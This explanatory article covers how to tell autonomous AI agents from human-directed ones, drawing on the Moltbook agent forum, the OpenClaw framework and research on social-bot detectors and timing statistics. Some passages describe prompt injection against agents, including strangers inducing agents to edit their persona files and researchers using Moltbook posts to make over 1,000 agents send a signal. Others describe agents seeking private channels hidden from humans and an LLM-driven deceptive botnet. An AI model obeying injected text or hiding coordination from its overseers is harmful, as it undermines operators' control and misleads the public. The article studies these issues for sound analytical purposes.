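# Telling Autonomous AI Agents Apart from Human-Directed Ones

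## What "autonomous" and "human-directed" mean

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and accounts so that it can take a series of actions without a person typing each one. Agents answer email, write and publish code, and post on social media. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and can send it instructions. When a striking post or message comes from an agent's account, onlookers seldom see what led to it. The agent may have chosen the action itself while pursuing a wider task, or its operator may have asked for exactly that action. Researchers who try to tell the two apart mostly use methods first developed to detect automated accounts and covert influence campaigns on networks built for people.

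An early, widely shared example came from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. One post there, a plea for spaces that humans could not observe, read, "Every time we coordinate, we perform for a public audience." The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy shared it with amazement. Business Today (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review later found that a human posing as a bot was behind the post. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, investigated the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. According to Live Science's *What is Moltbook?*, Stewart linked two of them to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist.

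"Linked to" is imprecise, though. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, a blogger's survey of the forum after its first weekend, describes an agent called Eudaemon_0 that campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents and favoured an app its own operator had built. The blogger attributed this mainly to the agent's excessive loyalty, "maybe with a side of direct human puppeteering". The posts would have looked the same to forum readers whether the operator wrote the advertisements or the agent knew the app from its daily work and promoted it unasked.

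### Why it matters who decided

In research on AI behavior, whether a post was autonomous or human-directed determines what it is evidence of. If models come to seek secrecy from people when no one is directing them, safety researchers need to know. But if an app seller typed the post, it is no evidence about the model, and if the seller told the model what to write, it shows only that the model will write such things on request.

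Responsibility also depends on whether an agent acted autonomously or at a person's direction. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) reports scholars' concern that accountability becomes harder to trace as AI systems act more on their own. An operator who ordered an attack is responsible for the attack, while one who released a careless agent is responsible for carelessness, and some of the blame may shift to whoever built the model or the software around it. Operators also have motives to misreport how autonomous an agent was, since saying it acted alone can serve as an excuse or as publicity. Astral Codex Ten mentions a Twitter account's claim that an agent was promoting an app "autonomously", which the blogger doubted.

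Site moderators also need to know whom to act against. Social networks have spent decades keeping bots out, while Moltbook, as Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* points out, tried to keep people out. Banning an operator stops a person who runs a fleet of agents, but it does little when the agents have picked up a bad instruction from a stranger's post. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) warns that one operator with many agents could fake a consensus and then deny owning the agents. Agent networks may soon be far larger. *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes Meta's chief executive in October 2026 as wanting "billions of Muses in a network", referring to the company's agent, Muse.

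### How a person may stand behind a post

Stewart told Huamani (2026), for *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, that the forum probably held some human writing, some AI writing, and "some kind of middle thing" in which an AI wrote and a human steered the topic. The middle is wide. From most human involvement to least, a person may have done any of the following:

1. Typed the post and sent it under the agent's name. On Moltbook this took little skill. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) notes that a human with an API key, the secret string that identifies an account to a site's software, could post on behalf of any registered agent.
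2. Dictated it. Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?* describes screenshots showing that users could order their agents to say whatever they wanted.
3. Approved a draft. The agent proposed the post and wrote it, and the person said yes.
4. Written the persona file, a text file that sets out who the agent is and how it should behave. Researchers at the Norwegian laboratory Simula found that agents named "AdolfHitler" and "TheHackerMan" were the most prolific manipulators on Moltbook. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, one of the researchers, Riegler, says that the agents did not come up with this on their own and that people had instructed them to behave so.
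5. Set a broad task. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, told Huamani that an agent ordered to "go post something on Moltbook" will produce something like a Reddit comment full of science-fiction tropes about AI.
6. Switched the agent on and left it alone.

An action is human-directed if a person specifically asked for it, wrote it or approved it. It is autonomous if nobody specifically asked for it or approved it and the agent chose it while pursuing something broader. Giving an agent a broad task, or simply switching it on, usually leads to autonomous actions. Persona files can lead to either kind, because "insult every user who replies" asks for particular acts and "be witty" does not. Mollick's remark is also a reason not to judge by how odd or lifelike a post seems, since a model trained on Reddit and science fiction will write about machine consciousness or a robot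 uprising after even a very bland prompt.

### Automated is a different question

Whether software carried out an action is a separate question from who decided on it. For example, someone at a shop might write an advertisement on Monday and set a scheduling program to publish it at nine on Friday. The post is automated but entirely human-directed, since a person chose the words, the place and the time.

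The reverse can also happen. An agent can decide that it needs a job done in the physical world and pay a person to do it. Platformer reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicts agents will post paid tasks for humans.

Commentary on Moltbook often confused whether an account is automated with whether a human directs it. Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz complained that the site could not check whether an agent "was actually AI or just a human with a script" (Fortune, 2026). An account run by a human with a script is both automated and human-directed, so it would pass a test for automation. The same article said Wiz's count of about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million agents meant that most of the agents "were not autonomous at all". But a count of owners shows only who could have given the agents orders.

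### A counterfactual test

In hard cases, it helps to ask whether the agent would have taken the same action without the instruction a person may have given, if everything else had stayed the same. If it would not have, the instruction directed the action.

Whether an action counts as human-directed should depend on whether a person gave an instruction that picks out that action. Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, a company that builds agent systems, holds that on Moltbook "nothing happens without explicit human direction", a remark that Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes with approval. People do create the accounts and write the prompts, and there would be no posts without that set-up. But if set-up were enough to make an action human-directed, no agent could ever act autonomously, and the word would no longer distinguish a manifesto that a person dictated from one that appeared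 while the operator slept. The instruction "Go post something" explains why there is a post, but not why the post demands encrypted channels rather than something else. The posting may therefore be human-directed and the demand autonomous, so anyone who calls an action autonomous should say which part they mean.

Language models also give different outputs on different runs, so the comparison is between how often an agent does something with the instruction and how often it does so without it. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an agent told to write about its own consciousness does so in 90 runs out of 100. If it does so in 2 runs out of 100 without the instruction, the instruction accounts for nearly all of the behavior. If it does so in 60, most of the behavior would have occurred anyway. The second case is realistic. Platformer notes that Anthropic's Claude models, which power many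 Moltbook agents, have a documented tendency to drift into talk of consciousness when they converse with each other. Because the operator asked for the post, it is still human-directed and the operator is answerable for it, but a researcher would learn that the model often writes about consciousness without being asked.

Experimenters can run the comparison directly. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) put thirteen agents on Moltbook and changed either the persona file, the model or the file of operating rules while holding everything else constant. Outsiders looking at a stranger's agent have neither its files nor its operator's messages, so they have to infer the answer from the traces it leaves.

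### Degrees, and single actions

Engineers have long graded machine autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment to the levels now used for self-driving cars. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues propose five levels named after the user's role: operator (here meaning someone who steers the whole workflow), collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They define autonomy as how far an agent's designers meant it to run without user involvement, and they distinguish this from capability. A simple agent that does sums unsupervised all day is therefore more autonomous than a very capable one that must consult its user before every step.

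Levels of this kind describe how someone designed an agent, but an investigator also needs to know whether a person directed a particular action. The same agent can write one post unprompted and publish another that its operator dictated, so a single label for the account would be wrong about one of them. Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion that one Moltbook agent founded, may be an example. The agent's operator said that it happened "while I slept". The blogger at Astral Codex Ten had noticed that agents on the forum were much better at founding things than at keeping them going, and suspected that the religion had survived with human help. They could both be right if the agent founded the religion on its own and people helped to keep it going. A post typed by a person can also set off replies from other agents that nobody ordered. Kahn (2026) explains in *In Moltbook hysteria, former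 top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* that a post about robot consciousness becomes part of the input of every agent that reads it and prompts more of the same.

Operators can influence how their agents behave without giving them instructions. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' Twitter accounts and compared them on 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users, even when the agents had no public bio. The researchers treat a missing bio as a sign that the owner had not configured the agent. This is a loose proxy, since an owner can leave the bio blank and still write a long persona file, which outsiders cannot see. The researchers' preferred explanation is that agents pick up an owner's habits from everyday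 chats and files. If so, an agent can promote its owner's interests in its owner's manner without any instruction that the counterfactual test could remove.

### How an OpenClaw agent works

Many Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, a free framework that Peter Steinberger launched in November 2025 and that people install on their own machines. OpenClaw can run on different language models, and *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) lists GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek among the options. The model reads and produces text, and ordinary software handles everything else the agent does.

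*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a folder of text files that supplies much of what the model reads. SOUL.md defines the agent's persona, AGENTS.md contains its operating rules, and IDENTITY.md gives its name and self-description. The software pastes these files into the model's prompt, so they affect everything it writes. The model itself retains nothing between sessions, so the agent keeps daily notes and a longer-term file, MEMORY.md, and reads them later.

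Tools turn the text into action. Pursuit's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* describes how an agent on Moltbook runs a command to fetch others' posts, reads the result, and can then run another command to publish its own.

Several things can prompt an agent to act. One is the heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at set intervals to look for things to do, every 30 minutes by default according to *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026). The agent works through a short checklist, which might cover email, the calendar and Moltbook, and goes idle again if nothing needs attention. OpenClaw has since turned the heartbeat into an ordinary scheduled job that operators can edit, and its *Heartbeat migration* gives the same half-hour default. Another trigger is a mention. Under OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, the template for the operating rules, the agent replies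 in group chats when someone addresses it, and also when it can add something useful or witty. The last trigger is a message from the operator, usually in a private chat on an app such as Discord. A post the operator dictated in that chat can reach Moltbook through the same command as a post that began with the heartbeat.

OpenClaw's default rules don't guarantee that a human approved a given post. The template tells agents to ask before tweeting or posting publicly, so an agent that obeyed it would publish nothing without approval. But operators can rewrite the rules, and *Governance Architecture* points out that limits in the persona file hold only to the extent that the model interprets them as binding. The March 2026 code had no hard-wired check to enforce them.

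The persona file's author is also uncertain. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* invites the agent to revise the file as it learns who it is, and asks it to tell the user when it does. A given line may therefore come from OpenClaw's developers, the operator or the agent. It may also come from a stranger, since *Autoreflection* (2026) notes that an attacker can get an agent to edit the file by prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it and wording it so that the model follows it as an instruction. Strangers can direct other actions this way too. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that security researchers used content on Moltbook to make more than 1,000 agent installations send them a harmless signal in under a week. Those actions were human-directed because a person decided on them, even though the operators had no part in them.

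### Moltbook

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. It resembles Reddit, with posts, comments and votes, but invites humans only to watch. Owners claim their agents by posting a verification message on Twitter, which publicly links many agents to a person. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. According to Luo and colleagues' summary of the site's documentation, humans cannot write posts directly. In practice, the API keys let them do so, and the enormous public record available to researchers therefore mixes agent behavior with an unknown amount of human behavior.

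### Weighing a clue

Outsiders usually can't observe the decision behind a post, so they have to weigh each clue by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the clue is under one explanation than under another. Suppose that 60 of every 100 autonomous posts appear within a minute of the agent's heartbeat, and that 20 of every 100 human-directed posts do. For a post with that timing, the ratio is 60 to 20, or 3, in favour of autonomy. The conclusion also depends on the odds before considering the clue. If one post in five is autonomous, those odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 percent, so the post is still more likely to be human-directed.

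The ratio of 20 in that example depends on the assumption that people who direct posts mostly do so by hand and at irregular times. If they put their dictated text into the heartbeat checklist instead, 60 of their 100 posts will also follow the heartbeat schedule, and the ratio will drop to 1. The timing would still distinguish software from hand typing, but it would not change the odds that a person directed the post.

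## How well bot detectors do against labelled accounts

Researchers have spent well over a decade writing programs to tell automated social media accounts from human ones, mostly on Twitter (now X). In this literature, a bot is usually an account that software runs wholly or in part, and a bot detector looks for signs of that software. Identifying who decided on a post is a different and harder task, but years of tests on bot detectors show how reliable an account's visible traces are even for the easier task of detecting automation.

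### From labelled accounts to a score

Most detectors are supervised, which means they learn from labelled examples. Researchers label each account in a collection "bot" or "human" and describe it with numbers called features, such as its age, its follower count and how often it posts. They then train a classifier on most of the accounts and test it on the rest. A classifier is a program that looks for combinations of features that go with one label or the other. It gives each new account a score, and whoever uses the score has to choose a threshold and treat every account above it as a bot.

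The best-known bot detector is Botometer, originally called BotOrNot. *Social Bots* (2023) describes how its makers extracted more than 1,000 features from profiles, posts, timing and social networks and fed them to a random forest. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which classifies an account through a series of yes-or-no questions. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) reports that a version with 100 trees and about 1,150 features reached an AUC of 0.95. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

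Botometer was free and easy to use, and social scientists adopted it widely. The Pew Research Center used it in 2018 to estimate that automated accounts posted two-thirds of the tweets linking to popular websites. Other researchers used it to count bots in elections or to remove them before studying how humans behave, so errors in its scores would have made many findings about online politics wrong.

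### Cyborgs

Some researchers saw early on that two labels, human and bot, were too few. In *Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts*, Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues (2012) sorted accounts into humans, bots and cyborgs. A cyborg was either a human assisted by software or a bot assisted by a human. The owner of a typical cyborg account occasionally tweeted by hand while a program posted headlines from a news feed.

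The researchers labelled 2,000 accounts as human, 2,000 as bots and 2,000 as cyborgs, usually after reading 60 or more tweets from each. They called an account human if its tweets contained original, intelligent and specific content, and a bot if it lacked such content, repeated itself, posted spam links, or followed and unfollowed people in bulk. Their classifier agreed with these labels 96 percent of the time and almost never confused a human with a bot. Most of its errors involved cyborgs, 3.3 percent of which it misclassified as humans and 5.1 percent as bots. It classified a larger set of more than 500,000 accounts as 53 percent human, 36 percent cyborg and 11 percent bot.

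By this estimate, more than a third of Twitter accounts already mixed human and automated posting, yet most later datasets went back to two labels. The criteria are also outdated. An agent running on a current language model writes original, specific posts all day, so a reader applying the 2012 rules would label it human. Another of the classifier's best clues was whether tweets came from a browser or phone, or through Twitter's API, which programs use. That clue doesn't help on Moltbook, where people who post under an agent's name also use the API.

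### Humans taken for bots

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on accounts that should have been easy to classify. They combined the official accounts of German and American politicians, a set of mostly self-declared bots, and a labelled set from Botometer's makers, for a total of 4,134 usable accounts. They collected each account's score every day for three months in 2019.

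The overall AUC was 0.85. It was 0.93 for distinguishing American politicians from the mostly English-language bots, but only 0.76 for distinguishing German politicians from German bots. Scores also changed over time. An earlier study of German politics had used a threshold of 0.76 on Botometer's scale from 0 to 1, and 27 percent of the newly collected bots scored above it at some times and below it at others during the three months. A researcher could therefore have counted the same account as a bot one day and as a human on another.

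In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) examined accounts that Botometer flagged in real research. Keller and Klinger had used Botometer to estimate that 9.9 percent of German parties' Twitter followers were bots during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the method in May 2019 and got 51.8 percent, or about 270,000 accounts. They closely read every 2,500th flagged account, 109 in total, and judged that none was a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, which was apparently enough for Botometer to give them a very high score.

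They also checked a sample of the nearly 198,000 accounts that another team had counted as bots in a study of tweets about vaccines. Of the 121 that still existed, 116 showed no sign of automation. Their owners included a pediatrician in California, a medical student in Rwanda and a former director at the World Health Organization. The other five accounts used some automation for harmless purposes such as posting job advertisements.

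The training labels may be part of the explanation. The largest group of "bots" in Botometer's training data came from a study of spammy accounts in 2009 and 2010 whose authors, according to Gallwitz and Kreil, never said that the accounts were automated. A classifier trained on such examples may learn to recognise spam, or merely unusual accounts.

The defenders' main reply is that any partly automated account counts as a bot. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023), whose writers include two of Botometer's developers, objects that Gallwitz and Kreil labelled accounts as human even when these cross-posted through apps or published news headlines automatically. Under those labels, a detector designed to find partial automation is marked wrong when it finds it. This is a fair objection to some of the labels. In the German sample, one local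 party branch often cross-posted from Facebook and Instagram, and six other people had sent at least one tweet through a mobile game. But the objection doesn't explain about a hundred of the 109 accounts, or the 116 vaccine accounts. Botometer's makers had made a similar suggestion about the German politicians, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked it. Of 27 politicians whom Botometer had wrongly flagged, one had synchronised her Facebook and Twitter accounts, and most of the rest had been inactive.

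Gallwitz and Kreil went too far in the other direction. They wrote that the best guess for the number of bots among the parties' followers was zero, and that they had yet to see one credible malicious social bot. But finding none in a sample of 109 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3 percent, which would be about 7,000 of the flagged accounts. They also inspected only accounts that Botometer had flagged, so they could not have found any bots it missed.

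### Rare bots and common humans

A detector can have low error rates and still be wrong on about half of the accounts it flags. If 5 percent of 10,000 accounts are bots, a detector that catches 90 percent of the bots and wrongly flags 5 percent of the humans will flag 450 bots and 475 humans.

| | Bots | Humans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 450 | 475 | 925 |
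| Not flagged | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |

Of the 925 flagged accounts, 450 are bots, or just under 49 percent. The detector flags 90 percent of bots and 5 percent of humans, a likelihood ratio of 18, so a flag is strong evidence that an account is a bot. But the odds before the test were 1 to 19, so a flag raises them only to 18 to 19. If half of the accounts had been bots, about 95 percent of those flagged would have been bots. Researchers often test on datasets with roughly equal numbers of bots and humans, so their results can look much better than what users will see on a real platform.

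Rauchfleisch and Kaiser made this adjustment with real scores by resampling their accounts so that 15 percent were bots, a published estimate for Twitter from Botometer's makers. At the threshold of 0.76, 41 percent of flagged accounts were human, and the detector missed about 80 percent of the bots. When the German politicians were the only humans in the sample, 76 percent of flagged accounts were human.

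The example also shows why counting flagged accounts is a poor way to measure how common bots are. The count would give a bot rate of 9.25 percent instead of 5. On a site with no bots, the same detector would flag 500 of 10,000 humans, giving a bot rate of 5 percent. Raising or lowering the threshold would change the estimate again. Gallwitz and Kreil call the practice circular, because setting the threshold requires knowing how common bots are, which is what the count is supposed to measure.

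A researcher who knows a detector's true-positive and false-positive rates can in principle estimate the actual share of bots by subtracting the false-positive rate from the flagged share and dividing by the difference between the two rates. Here that gives (9.25 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 5 percent. But the rates must hold for the population being studied, and Botometer's differed even between German and American politicians. Someone would have to check a sample of flagged and unflagged accounts by hand each time, and Cresci and colleagues also recommend manual checks.

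### High scores on familiar data

Researchers have reported nearly perfect results for newer detectors on benchmarks, the shared labelled datasets they use to compare methods. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023), Hays, Schutzman and colleagues investigated why by training very small decision trees, with at most four levels of questions, on the most popular Twitter benchmarks.

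On cresci-2017, one of the most widely used datasets of labelled accounts, a single yes-or-no question achieved 98 percent accuracy, two points below the best neural network. One question that worked was in effect whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake". The dataset's human accounts came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through Twitter, so they had all used the word. On another dataset, twibot-2020, asking whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82 percent accuracy, because verified accounts had been labelled human automatically. These questions work because of how researchers gathered and labelled the accounts, which has little to do with how bots behave.

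Hays and colleagues next tested whether a classifier trained on some datasets works on another. For each of ten benchmarks, they trained a random forest on all the others and tested it on that one. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly, for which guessing gives 0.5. The classifiers scored between 0.52 and 0.62 on seven benchmarks and between 0.77 and 0.84 on the other three. The researchers attribute the higher scores to shared accounts or similar methods of collection.

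Cresci and colleagues consider much of this unfair. They argue that a rule tuned to one dataset will naturally do well on it against a general-purpose detector, so the comparison does not discredit the general detector. They add that some bias is unavoidable, because one maker usually runs a whole botnet (a group of bots under common control) and its accounts share that maker's quirks. Nor, they say, can anyone draw a representative sample of all bots when their makers are trying to hide them. They also point out that Hays and colleagues tested only supervised detectors, whereas other methods look for groups of accounts that act together.

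The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Hays and colleagues offer their one-question rules as a way to expose weak datasets and say the rules would make poor detectors. Cresci and colleagues agree that supervised detectors transfer badly, and write that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem". If every botnet has its own quirks, as they say, a classifier trained on known botnets should struggle with an unfamiliar one. This matters for detecting AI agents, which differ from the Twitter bots of the 2010s in almost every respect.

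### Accounts that use language models

The first large test of this kind came soon after ChatGPT's release. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when refusing a request, and found 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100, about three-quarters seemed to belong to people quoting ChatGPT. But some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three dubious websites, and the researchers followed those links to find 1,140 accounts, which they named the fox8 botnet. These accounts promoted cryptocurrency, used stolen selfies, and followed and replied to each other.

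At its usual threshold, Botometer's recall on these accounts, the share of bots it catches, was close to zero. The accounts had moderate numbers of followers and a natural-looking mix of tweets, replies and retweets, and most were more than seven years old. Even experts struggled to recognise them one at a time. Yang and Menczer had found them because the operator carelessly failed to filter out the refusals.

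They then tried OpenAI's detector of machine-written text. It reached an F1 of 0.84 on a test set of fox8 accounts and an equal number of human accounts. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged accounts that are bots, and has a maximum of 1.) When they applied the same threshold to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, the detector flagged 815. They inspected the 250 with the highest scores, and only a few looked suspicious.

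Later detectors do much better on the fox8 data. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), which combines what an account writes with how it behaves, scores about 0.98 on it, and about the same on BotSim-24, a set of simulated accounts. But Yang and Menczer took fox8's human tweets from collections made years before ChatGPT's release, to be sure it had not written any of them, while the bots' tweets date from around 2023. A classifier could therefore score well by detecting mentions of recent events, much as the word "earthquake" was enough on cresci-2017.

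Detectors did less well in an experiment where the true identity of each account was known. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, used data from a purpose-built social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. Four programs controlled 20 bots each and promoted a political message over five days. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward and penalty, had taught the programs to gain influence without getting their accounts suspended. Like agents, they chose their own moves as circumstances changed, but they were not language-model agents like OpenClaw.

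Detectors trained on the standard Twitter benchmarks, and language models prompted to act as detectors, had accuracies between 0.39 and 0.56. One of them labelled every account a bot and was right 51 percent of the time, so bots must have made up about half of the accounts in the comparison, and most of the detectors did no better than chance. The participants' pooled reports reached 0.645, but that figure benefits somewhat from hindsight because the researchers gave more weight to reports from people who had turned out to be good at spotting bots. Without the weighting, accuracy was 0.584. Of the 80 bots, 38 were not reported by anyone.

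Retraining on labelled accounts from the experiment itself raised one detector's F1 from 0.56 to 0.72 and a language model's from 0.48 to 0.75. But nobody has such labels for a real campaign until someone has uncovered part of it.

Language models do not judge accounts reliably without such training. In a pilot for *MAG-Bot* (2026), a single model judged 100 accounts and got 56 right. The reported precision and recall imply that 73 were bots, so a program that always answered "bot" would have got 73 right.

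Detection based on features that are hard to fake looks more promising. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) tested 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts and found that an account's history alone identified bots as well as history and content combined. The result held after the researchers rewrote the bots' tweets to resemble human ones. However, it comes from a single dataset, and operators can buy old accounts. Account age would not have helped identify the fox8 accounts.

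As of late 2026, supervised detectors work well on accounts that resemble their training data and often fail on new kinds. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) calls this a "generalization gap" and argues for harder tests. It recommends comparing bots with very active humans instead of random users, training on older data and testing on newer, and testing detectors on platforms they weren't trained on.

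Such tests need fresh data, which has become harder to get. In the early 2010s, Twitter let Chu and colleagues make 20,000 requests an hour. In 2023, Twitter ended free API access for researchers, and Yang and Menczer warned that repeating their analysis or finding new botnets of the same kind might become impossible. Many researchers now work with redistributed collections or simulations. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026), for instance, sets out to test detectors on four simulated populations of model-driven accounts. One population contained only bots, so the researchers added 1,000 human accounts. Combining sources this way can introduce the kind of shortcut that Hays and colleagues found in the older benchmarks.

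### No label for who decided

Better data of the same type would still not show how far a person directs an account, which is what matters most for agents. In the experiment that La Gatta and colleagues analysed, people chose the topic and the rewards, and the software chose which account would post, when, and whom to follow. In the fox8 botnet, the 1,205 tweets that exposed the accounts were mostly refusals, and 81 percent of them came from requests for harmful or hateful content. Yang and Menczer conclude that the operator was instructing ChatGPT to write negative comments, among other things. Both sets of accounts are labelled "bot", even though the first picked its own actions in pursuit of a broad goal and the second published at least some material that a person had asked for.

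The cyborg category does not solve this, because it shows that a person and a program share an account but not which of them was responsible for a given tweet. A classifier can learn only the distinctions in its labels. To train or test one on autonomy, researchers would need posts labelled by whether a person asked for them, and none of these datasets contains that information.

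## Timing: regularity, bursts and daily rhythm

Every public post has a timestamp, so timing is the easiest evidence for an outsider to collect. Timing tests don't require access to an agent's files or its operator's messages, and several don't require labelled accounts. They check for signs of software in the gaps between posts, the minute of the hour and hour of the day when posts appear, and the similarity between different accounts' activity.

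### Regular, random and bursty gaps

The most common statistic is the coefficient of variation, or CoV. An analyst lists the gaps between an account's consecutive posts and divides their standard deviation σ, which measures how widely they spread, by their mean μ:

CoV = σ / μ

An account that posts at exact intervals has a CoV of 0, whether it posts every four minutes or every four hours, because the CoV doesn't depend on how often an account posts. If posting is random, meaning that a post is equally likely at every moment regardless of how long ago the last one was, the CoV is 1, because the standard deviation of the gaps between posts equals their mean. This kind of random posting is called a Poisson process.

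Many researchers report a rescaled version called the burstiness parameter, B. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) credits it to the physicists Kwang-Il Goh and Albert-László Barabási and gives the formula

B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ) = (CoV − 1) / (CoV + 1)

B is −1 for perfectly regular timing and 0 for random timing, and it approaches 1 for extreme bursts. A CoV of 0.5 becomes −0.33, and a CoV of 2 becomes 0.33. The conversion puts the CoV, which has no upper limit, on a scale from −1 to 1, but it adds no information.

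Both numbers ignore the order of the gaps. Ten short gaps followed by ten long ones have the same CoV as they would if shuffled, although the record looks far burstier when the short gaps are together. Analysts can measure order separately with the memory coefficient, which *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (2024) defines as the correlation between each gap and the next. Goh and Barabási (2008), in *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems*, used a slightly different measure of burstiness and found that emails, phone calls and library loans were strongly bursty but had little memory. Earthquakes and daily rainfall had both burstiness and memory.

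### Why people post in bursts

According to *Understanding the Heavy Tailed Dynamics in Human Behavior* (2015), people use Twitter both to send isolated tweets to all their followers and to have conversations in which several tweets go back and forth in a short time. Sleep and work add long silences, so there are many short gaps between tweets and a few very long ones.

A mixture like this pushes the CoV above 1. Suppose 90% of a person's gaps fall within conversations and average 5 minutes, while the other 10% average 5 hours. If the gaps within each group are random, with a CoV of 1, the combined gaps have a mean of 34.5 minutes and a standard deviation of about 130 minutes, giving a CoV of 3.8. Mixing random gaps with different average lengths always has this effect, because the difference between the averages adds to the spread within each group.

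Short records can hide irregular timing, however. Kim and Jo's *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences* (2016) shows that the CoV of n gaps cannot exceed √(n − 1), a limit it approaches when one gap takes up nearly all the time. Random posting gives about √((n − 1)/(n + 1)) instead of 1. An account with five posts has four gaps, so its CoV can't exceed 1.73, and random timing would typically give 0.77. This matters for agents because many of them post only a few times. *The Moltbook Illusion*, for example, classifies accounts with as few as five posts, but its most irregular category requires a CoV above 2, which an account with five posts cannot reach.

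Kim and Jo propose a corrected measure:

A = (√(n + 1) · CoV − √(n − 1)) / ((√(n + 1) − 2) · CoV + √(n − 1))

This burstiness measure equals −1 for regular records, 0 for random ones and 1 for maximally bursty ones, whatever their length. In a dataset of about 698 million tweets from 5.5 million American accounts, it removed the artificial ceiling on scores for accounts with few tweets.

### The entropy of the gaps

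Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. Gianvecchio, Xie and colleagues, in *Measurement and Classification of Humans and Bots in Internet Chat*, applied it to 1,440 hours of Yahoo! chat from 2007. They sorted the gaps between a user's messages into bins and calculated

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of gaps in each bin. If every gap falls in one bin, H is 0. If the gaps spread evenly over four bins, H is 2 bits (using logarithms to base 2).

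A bot that alternated strictly between 10-second and 50-second gaps would have an entropy of 1 bit, even though anyone could predict its next message. The researchers therefore also used conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about a gap once the preceding gaps are known:

H(X₁, …, Xₘ) − H(X₁, …, Xₘ₋₁)

This is 0 for the alternating bot, but it also drops towards 0 for random data when the record is short, because most long sequences of gaps occur only once and so seem to have only one possible continuation. To correct for this, the researchers added the share of sequences that occurred only once, multiplied by the ordinary entropy H. They calculated the total for several sequence lengths and kept the lowest.

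They set the cut-offs so that about 1 percent of human users would fall below them, and tested samples of 100 messages.

| Sample | Flagged by entropy of gaps | Flagged by corrected conditional entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Bots with a fixed timer | 172 of 172 | 172 of 172 |
| Bots with a random timer | 177 of 177 | 158 of 177 |
| Bots that replayed human messages on a timer | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Bots that responded to other users | 1 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
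| Humans | 7 of 1,713 | 11 of 1,713 |

Random timers did little to disguise the bots. Some of these bots waited between 45 and 125 seconds, with every delay equally likely, which gives a CoV of only 0.27. Delays drawn evenly from a fixed range cannot have a CoV above 0.58. Such a timer varies the gaps but does not produce the mixture of rapid exchanges and long silences found in human records.

Most of the bots that responded to other users went undetected by their timing. These bots replied to triggers, for instance a message ending in a question mark, so their timing followed that of the people around them. AI agents that answer mentions and comments work similarly. The researchers identified all 30 responder samples by patterns in message length, but those bots filled in templates, whereas a language model writes each reply afresh.

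Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues used the same entropy measure in *Who is Tweeting on Twitter*, the 2010 conference version of their Twitter research, and found it among their most useful features. They applied it only to accounts with more than 100 tweets, because an account might be silent for months and then tweet intensively for a short time. They thought that bots could imitate human timing only by tweeting much less often. That would seriously hamper a spammer, but not an agent whose operator wants two or three posts a day.

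### The minute of the hour

People usually post without regard to the minute hand, so over a long record their posts should fall about evenly across the sixty minutes of the hour. A program that starts on the hour or half-hour will produce peaks. Analysts can check for these with a chi-squared test, which divides the hour into slots and compares the observed number of posts in each, O, with the expected number, E:

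χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

If 120 posts were spread evenly over twelve five-minute slots, each slot would have about 10. If 43 posts fall in the first slot and 7 in each of the others, χ² is 118.8. For someone who posted without regard to the clock, χ² would exceed 19.7 only about one time in twenty.

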